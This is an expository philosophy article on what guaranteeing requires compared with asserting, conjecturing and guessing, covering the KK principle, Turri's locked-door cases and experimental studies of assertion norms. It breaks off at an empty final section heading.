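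Goodman and Salow also acknowledge another problem for the KK principle. Suppose someone is going to flip up to 1,000 fair coins in order, stopping at the first head. A spectator can surely know that he won't reach the last coin. There must then be an earliest coin that she knows he won't flip, say the thirty-first. She knows that the thirtieth won't land tails, since if it did he would flip the thirty-first. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this. But she also seems to know that if someone is going to flip a fair coin, nobody can know beforehand that it won't land tails. She can therefore conclude that he won't flip the thirtieth coin, which contradicts the assumption that the thirty-first was the earliest she could exclude. To keep the KK principle, Goodman and Salow have to say that people can sometimes know things that have a substantial chance of being false, which means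 that a guarantor could know that a guarantee is true even though it has a substantial chance of being false.

Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow defend the KK principle by considering how people find out what they know. A man who wonders whether he knows that the door is locked thinks about the door rather than examining his own mind. If he concludes that it is locked, he also concludes that he knows it is. Das and Salow argue that people can learn about their own knowledge in this way even if knowledge depends on reliability, so externalists don't have to reject the principle. A critic could reply that the man with the faulty bolt would have concluded just as readily that he knew.

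In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst argues that denying the principle leads to absurd remarks. Suppose that Kim, a nervous examinee, knows that Padua is in Italy but can't know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that if such cases are possible, they can happen to someone who is certain of exactly what she is in a position to know. He also assumes that someone who is certain it will rain and thinks it may be cold is certain that it will rain if it is cold. Kim is certain that Padua is in Italy and thinks that she may not know it. So she is certain, and therefore knows, that if she doesn't know Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy. But nobody could sensibly say "Even if I don't know it, Padua is in Italy."

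Dorst adds that she ought to accept a peculiar bet. The bet is off if she knows that Padua is in Italy. If she doesn't know, she wins a cent if it is in Italy and loses a dollar if it isn't. The bet pays her only when it was irrational to take it. Hawthorne and Isaacs (2023), in *Infelicitous Conditionals and KK*, reply that ordinary rules of thumb explain why such sentences sound bad, and that Dorst's tools predict poorly which sentences sound bad, whether or not the KK principle is true. Even if they are right, saying "The door is locked, whether or not I know it" would not reassure a family leaving on holiday.

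### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge concerns the thinking people actually do, whereas the weaker KK principle concerns what they are in a position to know. Sosa describes reflective knowledge as "apt belief aptly noted", meaning that a person's belief and their further belief that it amounts to knowledge are both true because of their competence.

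Turri reports three reasons that Sosa gives for ranking reflective knowledge above animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge is more closely connected with thinking for oneself, and its importance would explain why certain sceptical arguments have fascinated people for so long. It also gives the whole person control over actions that sight or memory might otherwise produce mechanically. Hilary Kornblith and John Greco doubt that it ranks higher. Reflection can go wrong, and a careful person with a poor grasp of statistics may do worse by reflecting on a gauge than by simply reading it.

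If the weaker KK principle is true, anyone with animal knowledge could gain reflective knowledge by thinking about it; otherwise, some people with animal knowledge could not.

### What second-order knowledge would add to a guarantee

Turri proposes that people may guarantee only what they know that they know. If the KK principle holds, this requires little more than knowledge. The operator with a load of 92 would have to stop and think before guaranteeing that the platform was within its limit, but she wouldn't need more evidence, and the husband wouldn't have had to go back to the door.

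If the principle fails, the operator needs a load under 90 to give the guarantee, although under 95 may be enough for her to assert the same thing. At 92, she could take something off the platform or buy a better gauge. Taking more readings would help if the gauge's error varied between readings, but not if it were constant. If she could do none of these things, she could not properly give the guarantee, even though she knew the load was within the limit.

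Salow doubts that extra levels of knowledge are worth having for their own sake. Suppose the lecture room has a fire limit of 355, and the officer in charge correctly counts 350 people. The officer then asks a trustworthy oracle whether the count was off by between 1 and 5, and the oracle says no. This rules out the situations, from 351 to 355 people, in which the officer would have failed to know that the room was within its limit. The officer now has many levels of knowledge instead of one. But the oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 356 people, so its answer is no evidence that the room is within the limit. If the officer should have recounted before asking the oracle, the officer should still recount.

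Salow suggests that we might instead judge how good someone's knowledge is by how much stricter the conditions for knowledge could become before that person lost it. By that measure, an operator with a load of 72 would still know that it was under 100 with any margin for error smaller than 28, but with a load of 92, only with a margin smaller than 8. People standing on the platform would have good reason to care about that difference, whether or not the operator knew that she knew.

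## What guessing and asserting require, 1996 to the present

If asserting requires more than guessing, and guaranteeing more than asserting, then how much guaranteeing requires depends on how much asserting does. Finding a requirement stronger than knowledge for guarantors is pressing only if asserting already requires knowledge. Philosophers have argued since 1996 about whether it does, and some have run experiments to find out.

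### The case for the knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson defended the knowledge norm of assertion in a 1996 paper, "Knowing and Asserting", and again in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. He compared assertion to a game such as chess, which wouldn't be the same game without its rules. In his view, someone who asserts something without knowing it lacks the authority to do so, like someone who gives orders to people he doesn't command.

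Much of his evidence comes from how people answer each other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "How do you know?" is almost always a fair reply to a plain statement. A husband who says a door is locked can't dismiss the question by replying that he never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" denies that he was entitled to say it. When asked whether the door is locked, a person with poor grounds for an answer will usually say "I don't know", although the question was only about the door.

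The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd even though it could well be true. One explanation is the knowledge norm, under which a speaker must know both halves to assert the sentence properly. But if the speaker knows that dogs bark, the second half is false, and nobody can know what is false.

Williamson also used lotteries to argue that assertion requires knowledge. Suppose a friend holds one ticket in a huge, fair lottery. Many people think it would be wrong to tell her before the draw, "Your ticket will lose", although it almost certainly will. If assertion required only high probability, the statement would be proper in a big enough lottery. Defenders of the knowledge norm say it is improper because nobody knows that the ticket will lose. By the same reasoning, a locksmith who knows only that one lock in a batch of ten thousand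 is faulty may say that a customer's lock is almost certainly sound, but not that it is sound. If that is right, a lower rate of faults would not be enough to let him say that it is sound.

He could hedge instead. A speaker who retreats from "It's locked" to "I think it's locked" or "It's probably locked" has replaced the claim with a weaker one, as the husband did before the holiday. Hedges can also go in the middle of a sentence. "John is, I believe, in his office" sounds natural, while "John is, I know, in his office" sounds redundant. The redundancy makes sense if a plain statement already presents the speaker as knowing.

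### Truth, justified belief and certainty

Matthew Weiner thinks that people must assert only what is true. This rule suits predictions, since someone who says "It'll rain before tonight" seems to do nothing wrong although she may not know it. The rule also requires evidence indirectly, because a speaker needs evidence to say only true things. But "Your ticket will lose," said to someone holding a lottery ticket, is nearly always true, so Weiner has to appeal to general rules of conversation to explain what is wrong with saying it.

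Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey require only that a claim be reasonable to believe. Their strongest examples are well-founded mistakes, which many people don't regard as improper. Lackey adds "selfless" assertions, in which a speaker recognizes that she has excellent evidence for a claim but, for some other reason, can't believe it. For example, a mother might see proof that her son stole money, still not believe it, and properly tell the police that he did. Turri's *Selfless Assertions* reports four experiments in which people thought that such speakers did believe and know what they said, so these examples may not count against the knowledge norm.

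Douven has a plausible answer to the argument from "How do you know?" He takes the question to be a request for reasons. People phrase it in terms of knowledge because someone with good reasons usually does know. Lotteries are harder for him and Lackey, because it is reasonable to believe that a given ticket will lose.

Jason Stanley argues that asserting something requires certainty, since "It's locked, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds nearly as bad as Moore's sentence. Most philosophers find this too strict for everyday talk, and if it were right, a guarantor could need very little more than an asserter does. Sanford Goldberg argues that the requirement varies with what speaker and hearers can reasonably expect of each other. The usual standard may be knowledge, but it can drop to reasonable belief or rise to certainty. On his view, the husband could need better grounds for saying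 "It's locked" before a week's holiday than on a walk to the mailbox, even if he were only asserting it both times.

### Asking people what a speaker should say

All these philosophers appeal to what sounds right, so several researchers have asked large numbers of other people what they think. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015), Turri gave 193 Americans short stories about a woman named Mallory. In one story, she runs a coffee shop and a customer asks whether the coffee is from Colombia. Some participants read that Mallory knows it is, and others that she doesn't know whether it is. In the first group, 94% agreed that she should say it is from Colombia, compared with 4% in the second.

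A person who doesn't know whether the coffee is Colombian may have no idea either way, in which case every proposed rule except Weiner's would forbid her to say that it is. Turri therefore ran two smaller experiments, adding in one that Mallory believes the coffee is Colombian and in the other that she has evidence that it is. Knowledge still made a large difference. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), average agreement was 5.69 when Mallory had evidence and knew, and 3.19 when she had evidence but didn't know. But "has evidence" could mean only slight evidence, and Douven would also object to a claim based on that. A useful test needs a speaker who has excellent evidence but still doesn't know.

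Turri had tested such a case in 2013. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory wrongly lists one. Most participants thought Maria should not say she has one.

Reuter and Brössel, in *No Knowledge Required*, suspected that Turri had skewed the answers by drawing attention to the inventory's errors, and by asking what Maria should say instead of what she may say. They gave 213 people a similar story in which an electronic database misleads Maria and she tells her guest that she has the watch. The share who approved of her false statement depended heavily on how they told the story and put the question:

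| | "Should Maria tell her guest?" | "Was Maria permitted to tell her guest?" |
|---|---|---|
| Maria knows the database is imperfect | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| No mention of imperfection | 62.5% | 87.8% |

They then compared false statements made for good reasons with true statements made without them. In one story, Maria says that there is a Rolex in her safe. She saw it there recently, but a burglar has since taken it. About 91% of readers thought that she was permitted to say this. In another, Maria has forgotten that she owns the watch and says that there isn't one in the safe, which is true only because a burglar took it. About 26% thought that she was permitted to say this, and about another 26% couldn't decide. In similar stories about a costume party, 81% thought that the well-founded false statement was permitted, and 17% thought that the luckily true one was.

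Kneer found much the same in *The norm of assertion* (2018). In one of four experiments, 337 people read about June, who tells a friend the time from a station clock that stopped weeks ago. When the clock happened to be right, 95% thought June should say it was 5.30, although only 38% thought she knew it. When the clock was wrong, 65% still thought she should say it, and 85% thought saying it was appropriate or permissible.

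Kneer also tested whether belief alone was enough to justify an assertion. In the scenario, Carlos tells an elderly woman at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93% of participants approved of his telling her. When he had only a hunch, 16% approved, although most accepted that he believed what he said.

Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, repeated the comparison with 1,091 people in their own languages. In one case, Bob has good reason to think his colleague drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Asked whether Bob should say that she drives an American car, 80% of participants in the United States, 75% in Germany and 83% in Japan said yes. For Carlos's hunch, 12%, 7% and 2% said yes. All three countries are rich and industrialised, and Kneer doesn't claim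 to have found a universal rule.

### Why the wording mattered

A reader of the watch story knows that Maria doesn't own the Rolex. If asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she owns it, the reader may answer as a well-informed adviser would and say no, because it isn't true and she wants to tell the truth. Maria could still have every right to say it. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, tested this explanation. They found that most people took "should say" to be about what would serve the speaker's interests. When they changed the materials to prevent this reading, people overwhelmingly allowed well-founded false assertions.

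Turri defends his wording with the experiments in *The distinctive “should” of assertability*. Participants also rated how true, moral, rational, polite, legal and foolish an assertion was, and its truth best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. This doesn't settle the matter, because an adviser who knew all the facts would also care mainly about the truth of what Maria said.

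Turri's stronger complaint, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, is that Kneer's answer options didn't match. Kneer offered a plain yes or no on whether Bob should say that Jill drives an American car, but made people choose between "really knows" and "merely believes" when he asked about knowledge. Turri gave 185 people matching options. When the claim was false, 93% chose "should" over "should not", but only 22% chose "actually should" over "only thinks he should". For knowledge, 60% chose "knows" over "doesn't know", and 2% chose "actually knows" over "only thinks he knows". Much of Kneer's gap between what people should say and what they know therefore came from his answer options. But 60% said that Bob knew something false, which suggests that many were describing how things looked to him. That makes the plain options a poor measure of knowledge.

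The disagreement about Maria's imperfect inventory also depended on wording. Turri retested his original story on 210 people, with and without the sentence saying that the inventory was imperfect, and reported in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* that removing the sentence made no difference. When Maria didn't have the watch, about 19% thought she should say she had it, compared with 93% when she did. Reuter and Brössel had changed more than that sentence. Their version that mentions no imperfection says that the database was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to Maria", which may have led readers to judge from her point of view.

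Turri then asked 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying she had the watch. With the plain options, 98% said it did when she had the watch, but only 40% when she didn't, although her evidence was the same. If people judge justification partly by the outcome, a norm of justified belief depends on truth more than its defenders suppose.

Another reply, from Williamson, is that people call Maria's mistake permissible because they excuse it. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, think the evidence counts against him. About half of people deny that any rule was broken when somebody breaks one blamelessly, but far more than half approve of well-founded false assertions. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants answer that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently, and almost nobody chose that answer.

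On balance, the experiments suggest that people permit a false statement made for good reasons, while recognising that a true one would have been better. Kneer and Marsili similarly treat truth as a measure of whether an assertion succeeds, not of whether the speaker was allowed to make it. If this is right, asserting requires less than the knowledge Williamson thought it did. Guaranteeing could then require more than asserting without requiring anything beyond knowledge.

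The case for a lower standard rests mostly on stories in which little is at stake, such as those about a watch at a dinner party or the time of day. The speakers in Kneer's stories also don't vouch for anything in the way the husband would have before the holiday. When Turri and Wesley Buckwalter varied the stakes in a study of over 600 people, they found that judgements about knowledge best predicted whether people thought someone should put a claim in writing.

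Guarantors supposedly risk more credibility than other speakers, and there is some evidence about how speakers lose it. Kneer and Marsili describe experiments by Mélinda Pozzi and Diana Mazzarella, who found that confident speakers kept their reputations after saying something false that they believed for good reasons, but lost some credibility after saying something true that they believed for bad ones. A careful guarantor whose guarantee proves false might therefore hope for some leniency, but people who lost something by relying on it might be less forgiving than participants reading a story.

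### Saying things that are probably false

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) set a much lower requirement. Suppose John is bringing takeaway, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance it will be Indian and a 25% chance it will be Chinese, with Thai and Italian less likely still. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can say "He'll bring Indian" without anyone minding. Or suppose Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer to the question of who will win, although it has only a 25% chance of being true.

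They also dispute the usual view of lotteries. When Miriam says she has bought a lottery ticket instead of saving for retirement, her friend Lucy can reasonably exclaim "You're not going to win the lottery!" Lucy would sound less reasonable if she told Miriam to throw the ticket away because it was going to lose. People seem to accept such remarks when the tiny chance of winning makes no difference to the decision, and to object when it does.

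Their clearest case is a game show. A contestant says that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, the host tells her to guess, and she says "The war started in 1760." Both statements are acceptable separately, but "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" still sounds absurd. The knowledge norm can't explain why only the combination sounds wrong, since she already broke that norm by saying "1760" without knowing. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that people who state something must act as though they are certain of it while they are speaking. Commands seem to work similarly, since "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd even though people don't need to know that a command will be obeyed in order to give it.

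One could object that the contestant is guessing, not asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that they are studying every use of a declarative sentence to communicate something, and that nobody has found a way to separate assertions from guesses without building the stricter rule into the definition. They also deny that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win". The two can't mean the same thing, because a speaker can add "but I don't know" only to the second.

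Mandelkern and Dorst's examples show that people often make plain statements on weak grounds, but the hearers usually know how weak the grounds are. The host has just told the contestant to guess, and nobody expects Liam to have inside information about the takeaway. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that a witness under oath shouldn't just say what she thinks. On their account, a casual assertion has to meet the same standard as a guess, and the standard rises when speaker and hearer expect more. A guarantor could therefore need much better grounds than Liam because the hearers expect more, even if not every assertion requires knowledge.

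### What makes a guess good

"It'll be Claire" can be a sensible thing to say even when it is probably false. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) explain this by proposing that guessers trade accuracy against specificity. Guessers want to say something likely to be true, but also to rule out as many possible answers as they can.

In their example, four law schools have accepted Latif. Going by past applicants, there is a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a good guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". But "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it is 62% likely. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although it is slightly more likely than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%).

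We can see how the trade-off produces this pattern by scoring each guess as its probability multiplied by a fixed factor once for every school it rules out. The factor is larger for someone who cares more about being specific.

| Guess | Probability | Factor 1.2 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.66 | 1.28 | **3.04** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.98 | **1.53** | 2.72 |
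| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | **1.06** | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 70% | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.40 |

The best guess changes with the factor, but it is never "Yale, Stanford or NYU", because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be right. "Not Yale" is never the best guess for the same reason. Ben Holguín had already described this pattern, in which a guess that includes one possible answer should include every likelier one. He also argues that people's beliefs are their best guesses. If that is right, and people are entitled to say what they believe, then an ordinary assertion is a kind of guess.

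The theory has critics. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, keep the trade-off but offer a simpler account of it. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) concerns guesses that contradict each other. The best single answer to "Where will Latif go?" is Yale, but the best answer to "Will Latif go to Yale?" is no. The two answers are tolerable together as guesses, but a guarantor could hardly vouch for both.

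Even guessing, the bottom rung of the ladder, therefore has a requirement. A guesser doesn't need much evidence but shouldn't go against the evidence she has, so guessing "Harvard" for Latif would be a mistake even if he went there. Turri's pure blind guesses meet this requirement automatically. The trade-off also lets a cautious speaker meet a high standard by saying less. A locksmith who can't properly guarantee that a lock will last ten years may be able to guarantee that it will last one, without examining it further.

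### Whether conjecture demands more than assertion

Simion (2022) argues in *The epistemic normativity of conjecture* that conjecture demands more than assertion, whereas most philosophers would put it somewhere between guessing and asserting. She holds that people may conjecture something only if they know that they have some warrant to believe it, but not enough. By warrant, she means roughly the support that makes a belief proper.

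Simion distinguishes conjecturing from putting forward a hypothesis. People may put forward a hypothesis with no evidence, just to see what follows. But if a lecturer says "I conjecture that I will teach epistemology next year" and had no reason to think so, her colleagues can fairly criticise her. Simion adopts Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's view that people who conjecture express a belief that they have some reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe the claim. People who assert a claim express only a belief in the claim itself.

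One argument for the usual ordering is that conjecturing expresses a weaker attitude than asserting, and a weaker attitude needs less support. Simion replies that an attitude can be permissible even when expressing it is not. For example, a man may be entitled to dislike his neighbour but not to be rude to him.

The small child who turned the key may say that the door is locked if she knows it is, but she can't meet Simion's condition for conjecturing. Her evidence is better than conjecture requires, but she lacks knowledge about that evidence. If Simion is right, the ladder mixes requirements on the speaker's evidence with requirements on what she knows about it, and an act can require little of one kind and much of the other. Conjecture would then resemble guaranteeing as Turri understands it, because both would require speakers to know something about their own epistemic standing, while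 plain assertion would not.

A critic could reply that a woman who knows the door is locked but says "I conjecture that it's locked" has only understated her case. She misleads people about her evidence, but it seems strange to say her grounds fall short of what conjecture requires.

The requirement is also awkward in borderline cases. Suppose that sufficient warrant means enough warrant for knowledge, and that the load on the platform is 96. If Williamson is right about margins for error, the operator doesn't know that the load is under 100, so under the knowledge norm she may not assert it. But for all she knows the load is 92, and if it were, she would know it was under 100. She therefore can't know that her warrant is insufficient, and may not conjecture that the load is under 100 either, though she could still report the gauge reading.

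## Turri's proposals for what guaranteeing requires, 2010 to 2016

John Turri ranks speech acts by how much credibility the speaker stakes. Guessing is at the bottom, followed by conjecturing and asserting, with swearing and guaranteeing at the top. In his 2010 paper about the locked door, Turri adds the premise that the more credibility an act stakes, the stricter its epistemic norm. If asserting requires knowledge, then guaranteeing requires more than knowledge, and Turri has to explain what that could be.

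### Credibility as a deposit

Turri compares conversation to a game in which every player has an account of credibility and puts down a deposit from it for each move. The deposit is zero for guessing, small for conjecturing, and large for guaranteeing and swearing. The house returns the deposit, often with interest, if the player had good enough grounds for the move, and otherwise keeps it.

The ranking is rough. Competent speakers can disagree about whether swearing stakes more than guaranteeing, or whether a confident conjecture stakes more than a hedged assertion. Adverbs also matter, since someone who absolutely guarantees something stakes more than someone who merely guarantees it. But Turri thinks anyone who sincerely ranked conjecturing above asserting would not fully understand the words.

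Nobody can know something false, so if a guarantor needs knowledge or more, one who turns out to be wrong always loses the deposit, however careful he was. This seems harsh, and it fits poorly with Pozzi and Mazzarella's finding that confident speakers kept their reputations after well-founded mistakes, although a confident speaker isn't necessarily giving a guarantee.

### What changes before the holiday

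Turri invented the door cases to answer an argument by Keith DeRose about the word "know". DeRose is a contextualist, who thinks that how well placed a person must be to count as "knowing" something depends on the conversation where the word is used. On his view, the husband can truly say on the walk to the mailbox that he knows the door is locked. Once his wife has talked about burglaries, the standard is higher, and he can no longer truly say it. Invariantists think the standard is the same in every conversation.

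DeRose argues that invariantists can't accept the knowledge norm of assertion. If people are well enough placed to assert something exactly when they know it, and the requirement for asserting varies with the setting, then what counts as knowing must vary too. Turri keeps the knowledge norm but denies that the requirement for asserting varies. He says that before the holiday, the husband still knows that the door is locked and is still well enough placed to assert it. But if the husband said "It's locked" again, he would be guaranteeing it, and he isn't well enough placed to do that.

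The same words often perform different acts. Turri imagines Elaine telling her friends not to say they'll come to her party unless they absolutely promise to. If Sally replies, "I'll come to your party, Elaine. And I'll bring guacamole", she has promised to come but not to bring guacamole. He also imagines a community of mute people who assert things by writing on small blackboards in yellow chalk. When something important is at stake, the reader may hand the writer a piece of purple chalk, and the writer guarantees the sentence by tracing over it in purple. Turri thinks the wife's speech about the burglaries serves the same purpose as handing over the purple chalk.

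Turri argues that the husband wants to assure his wife, that they both understand a mere assertion won't do it, and that she has implied that standing by his words would. He concludes that standing by his words must amount to more than asserting. But people also reassure each other by repeating themselves. On the way to the mailbox, for example, the wife says "All right" as soon as her husband repeats that the door is locked.

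A bigger problem with the comparison is that the wife's challenges differ. On the way to the mailbox, she says only that her husband sometimes makes mistakes. Before the holiday, she also mentions the faulty bolt, and he may have retreated because this defeater meant he no longer knew the door was locked. Schaffer and Knobe find a similar fault in a well-known pair of cases about depositing cheques before Monday. The low-stakes and high-stakes versions differ in at least two ways, so rival theories can explain people's reactions by different factors.

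In *Extensions and Connections*, Turri tells a true story that suggests the bolt matters. His family was pulling out of the driveway for a holiday when his wife, Vivian, asked whether the door was locked. He said it was. She began thinking aloud about some recent burglaries, and he answered, "I know it's locked, Viv." That satisfied her, and they drove off without checking. Turri counts his answer as a guarantee. The burglaries were as worrying as in the invented case, but nobody had mentioned a faulty bolt.

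Other philosophers explain the husband's retreat without supposing that he was about to guarantee anything. Some think high stakes make it harder to know things, whether or not anyone mentions the stakes. Vollet (2020) argues that assertion requires epistemic certainty, which could be harder to attain when more is at stake. An advantage of Turri's explanation is that the husband doesn't stop knowing something merely because the family is going further than the mailbox.

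Turri also suggests, more tentatively, that when "It's locked" becomes a guarantee, "I think it's locked" becomes the way to make a plain assertion. Everyone agrees that the husband may say "I think it's locked" before the holiday. If that is an assertion, and assertion requires knowledge, he must still know that it is locked. But he seems to be hedging rather than making a plain assertion, because he could naturally have added "but it might not be", which sounds contradictory after "It's locked".

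### What could be more than knowledge

A referee for the 2010 paper doubted that any epistemic state was above knowledge. Turri replied that one person can know a thing better than another, that knowing that one knows is a greater achievement than knowing, and that understanding why something is so takes more than knowing that it is so.

For convenience, he assumes that people know something only if it has a probability of 1 on their evidence. No probability is higher than 1, so a guarantor can't need a higher one. He suggests these alternatives:

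- Overdetermined evidence: the guarantor has so much evidence that the claim would still have a probability of 1 if some of it were missing.
- Probable knowledge: on the guarantor's evidence, it is more likely than not, or highly likely, that they know the claim.
- Second-order knowledge: the guarantor knows that they know the claim.

Turri says that any of these would serve his purpose in the paper, but he prefers second-order knowledge. He calls this the KK account of guaranteeing. He says it isn't enough for somebody else to know that the guarantor knows. A daughter watching from the window might know that her father knows the door is locked, but that wouldn't entitle him to guarantee it while he was in doubt himself.

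The assumption about probability excludes the answer most people would think of first, that a guarantor just needs a smaller chance of error than someone who knows. For example, a man might know that the door is locked when there is one chance in a thousand that it isn't, while a guarantor might need that chance to be one in a million. Turri says nothing essential depends on the assumption, but without it he would have to explain why a higher probability isn't enough.

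In *Prospects and Horizons*, Turri describes an experiment he ran with Ori Friedman and Ashley Keefner. Participants read about Gary, who is suing the Blue Cab Company because a taxi destroyed his prize-winning roses. Some read that 80% of the cabs on the road were Blue Cabs, and others that the cab in question was 80% likely to be a Blue Cab. Both groups put the probability that a Blue Cab did it at just under 80%. But those who read the general figure were less likely to say that the jurors knew a Blue Cab was responsible, and less likely to say that the jurors should rule against the company. The difference in their judgements about knowledge fully accounted for the difference in their judgements about the verdict. People apparently want more than a probability before a jury acts, although 80% is much lower than any guarantor would be happy with.

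Probable knowledge is less of a separate option than it looks. In the earlier example, the platform can carry any load under 100 units, and the operator's gauge has a margin for error of 5. If, for all she can tell, the load could be anywhere within 5 units of its actual value, with every value in that range equally likely, and if Williamson is right about margins for error, the requirements are as follows.

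| Requirement | Loads that meet it |
|---|---|
| She knows that the load is under 100 | Under 95 |
| It is more likely than not that she knows | Under 95 |
| It is at least 90% likely that she knows | 91 or less |
| She knows that she knows | Under 90 |

If the load is 92, the possible loads run from 87 to 97. She would know that the platform was within its limit at any load under 95, and four-fifths of the range falls below that. In this case, requiring it to be more likely than not that she knows adds nothing to requiring knowledge. Requiring it to be highly likely adds almost as much as requiring second-order knowledge.

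### From "I know" to the authority to guarantee

Turri found a use for the KK account in 2013, when he was trying to explain how people give guarantees by saying "I know". His explanation has four assumptions:

- People may assert only what they know.
- People may guarantee only what they know that they know.
- People mainly assert things by uttering declarative sentences.
- Anyone who performs an act represents themselves as having the authority to perform it, as a justice does by pronouncing a couple married.

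Suppose the husband says "I know it's locked". The argument then goes as follows:

1. He has asserted that he knows the door is locked.
2. In doing so, he has represented himself as having the authority to assert that he knows it.
3. Since people may assert only what they know, he has represented himself as knowing that he knows it.
4. Since guaranteeing requires knowing that one knows, he has represented himself as having the authority to guarantee that the door is locked.

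Turri assumes the KK account here without proving it, and he admits that it is newer than his other assumptions. But he thinks the argument also gives the account some support. Austin, Chisholm and Sellars all saw an important connection between "I know" and guaranteeing, and the KK account helps to explain it. Overdetermined evidence would explain it less neatly, because people who say "I know" don't represent themselves as having more evidence than they need.

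Turri says that people may guarantee something *only if* they know that they know it. This makes second-order knowledge necessary for a guarantee, but the last step of his argument also needs it to be sufficient, as far as epistemic norms go. Similarly, passengers may board an international flight only if they have a ticket, but they also need a passport.

The argument also depends on the knowledge norm of assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst hold that people may sometimes assert things they don't know, and many of the experiments on assertion suggest that people may assert whatever they reasonably believe. If they may, the husband who says "I know it's locked" represents himself only as reasonably believing that he knows it. To keep the connection with "I know", Turri would have to let people guarantee whatever they reasonably believe they know, and a careful guarantor could then be wrong without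 doing anything improper.

Representing oneself as having the authority to guarantee something is different from guaranteeing it. In *Extensions and Connections*, Turri explains how doing the first can amount to doing the second, using the example of a police officer who stops a speeding driver and says, "I'm able to let you off with a warning this time." The driver will understand that she has let him off, because she would hardly mention her authority if she didn't mean to use it. She could add "but I'm not going to", which would be cruel but not ridiculous. Turri contrasts her with someone who says "You can count on me" and immediately denies having made any commitment, which is ridiculous. If "I know" works like the officer's remark, then "I know it's locked, but I don't guarantee it" should sound unhelpful but not contradictory, and it seems to.

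### A nurse and a boy

Second-order knowledge and overdetermined evidence often go together, since people who check something repeatedly tend to think about whether they know it. In two examples, however, one is present without the other.

A nurse needs to know whether a fridge full of vaccines is below 8°C. Its only thermometer, a make she has never used, reads 4°C. She finds a certificate showing that a laboratory tested the thermometer last month and found it accurate to within half a degree. She thinks this over and correctly concludes that she knows the fridge is cold enough. She needs both the reading and the certificate, because without the certificate she would have no reason to trust the thermometer. So she has second-order knowledge, but her evidence isn't overdetermined.

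A boy at a harbour hears from a fisherman, then from his aunt and a girl selling ice cream, that the last ferry has left. All three watched it go, and none of them has spoken to the others. Any one of their reports would have been enough for the boy to know that it had left, so his evidence is overdetermined. But he has no second-order knowledge, because he has never considered whether he knows that the ferry has left or whether these people are reliable.

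On the KK account, the nurse may guarantee to a doctor that the fridge is cold enough, but the boy may not guarantee to a stranger that the last ferry has left. If guarantors instead need overdetermined evidence, the boy may give his guarantee and the nurse may not.

The nurse does seem entitled to give her guarantee. People often vouch for things based on one good instrument, and "I guarantee it's cold enough, though I've only got one thermometer" doesn't sound absurd. The boy's case is harder to judge. If the stranger asks whether he is sure, the boy will probably think about it and come to know that he knows. He may be careless if he gives the guarantee without thinking, but the stranger can still safely rely on him.

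Suppose the boy's aunt then admits that she was thinking of yesterday's ferry, and the laboratory withdraws the nurse's certificate. The boy still knows that the ferry has left, because he has two other witnesses. The nurse no longer knows that the fridge is cold enough, but she can tell the doctor exactly what her claim depended on, and she will see at once why the laboratory's letter matters. If all three of the boy's witnesses turned out to have been looking at the wrong boat, he might not see why that mattered. A doctor with a whole village to vaccinate would want a guarantor who had a second thermometer and had thought about whether both were reliable.

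Turri's description of the husband fits overdetermined evidence at least as well as second-order knowledge. Turri says the husband goes back to gather extra evidence by "double- or maybe even triple-checking". One careful look at the bolt would probably be enough for the husband to know that he knows the door is locked, so checking again would add surplus evidence.

### Whether a higher stake brings a stricter norm

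In Turri's game, two moves could require different deposits but have the same conditions for getting the deposit back. Similarly, a lie breaks a rule against lying whether it is told in court or at dinner, though only the lie in court risks prison. Guaranteeing might likewise require only knowledge, as asserting does on Turri's view, but carry a heavier penalty for people who lack it.

This would also explain why the husband goes back to the door. If he stands to lose a lot by guaranteeing something he doesn't know, he would be prudent to make sure that he knows it. A man who bets a thousand pounds that the door is locked will check it more carefully than a man who bets one pound, although both win if it is locked. Sensible guarantors would then want second-order knowledge, even if guaranteeing doesn't require it.

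Turri would reply that a guarantee invites people to rely on it more heavily than an assertion does, so it ought to have a more demanding norm. This has some plausibility, because a man who guarantees something with no idea whether he knows it seems reckless, even if he does know it. But the recklessness might be a moral fault, since he is risking other people's belongings, and Turri himself distinguishes epistemic norms from moral ones. People usually ask for guarantees when something practical is at stake, so it is hard to find an example that involves only the epistemic norm.

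Williamson (2005), in *Contextualism, subject-sensitive invariantism and knowledge of knowledge*, gives a similar explanation of high-stakes decisions. He suggests that when the stakes are high, a person can seem wrong to act on what he knows because he doesn't know that he knows it. If he is right, people may expect this second-order knowledge whenever the stakes are high, even when no one is giving a guarantee.

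### Whether asserting already requires second-order knowledge

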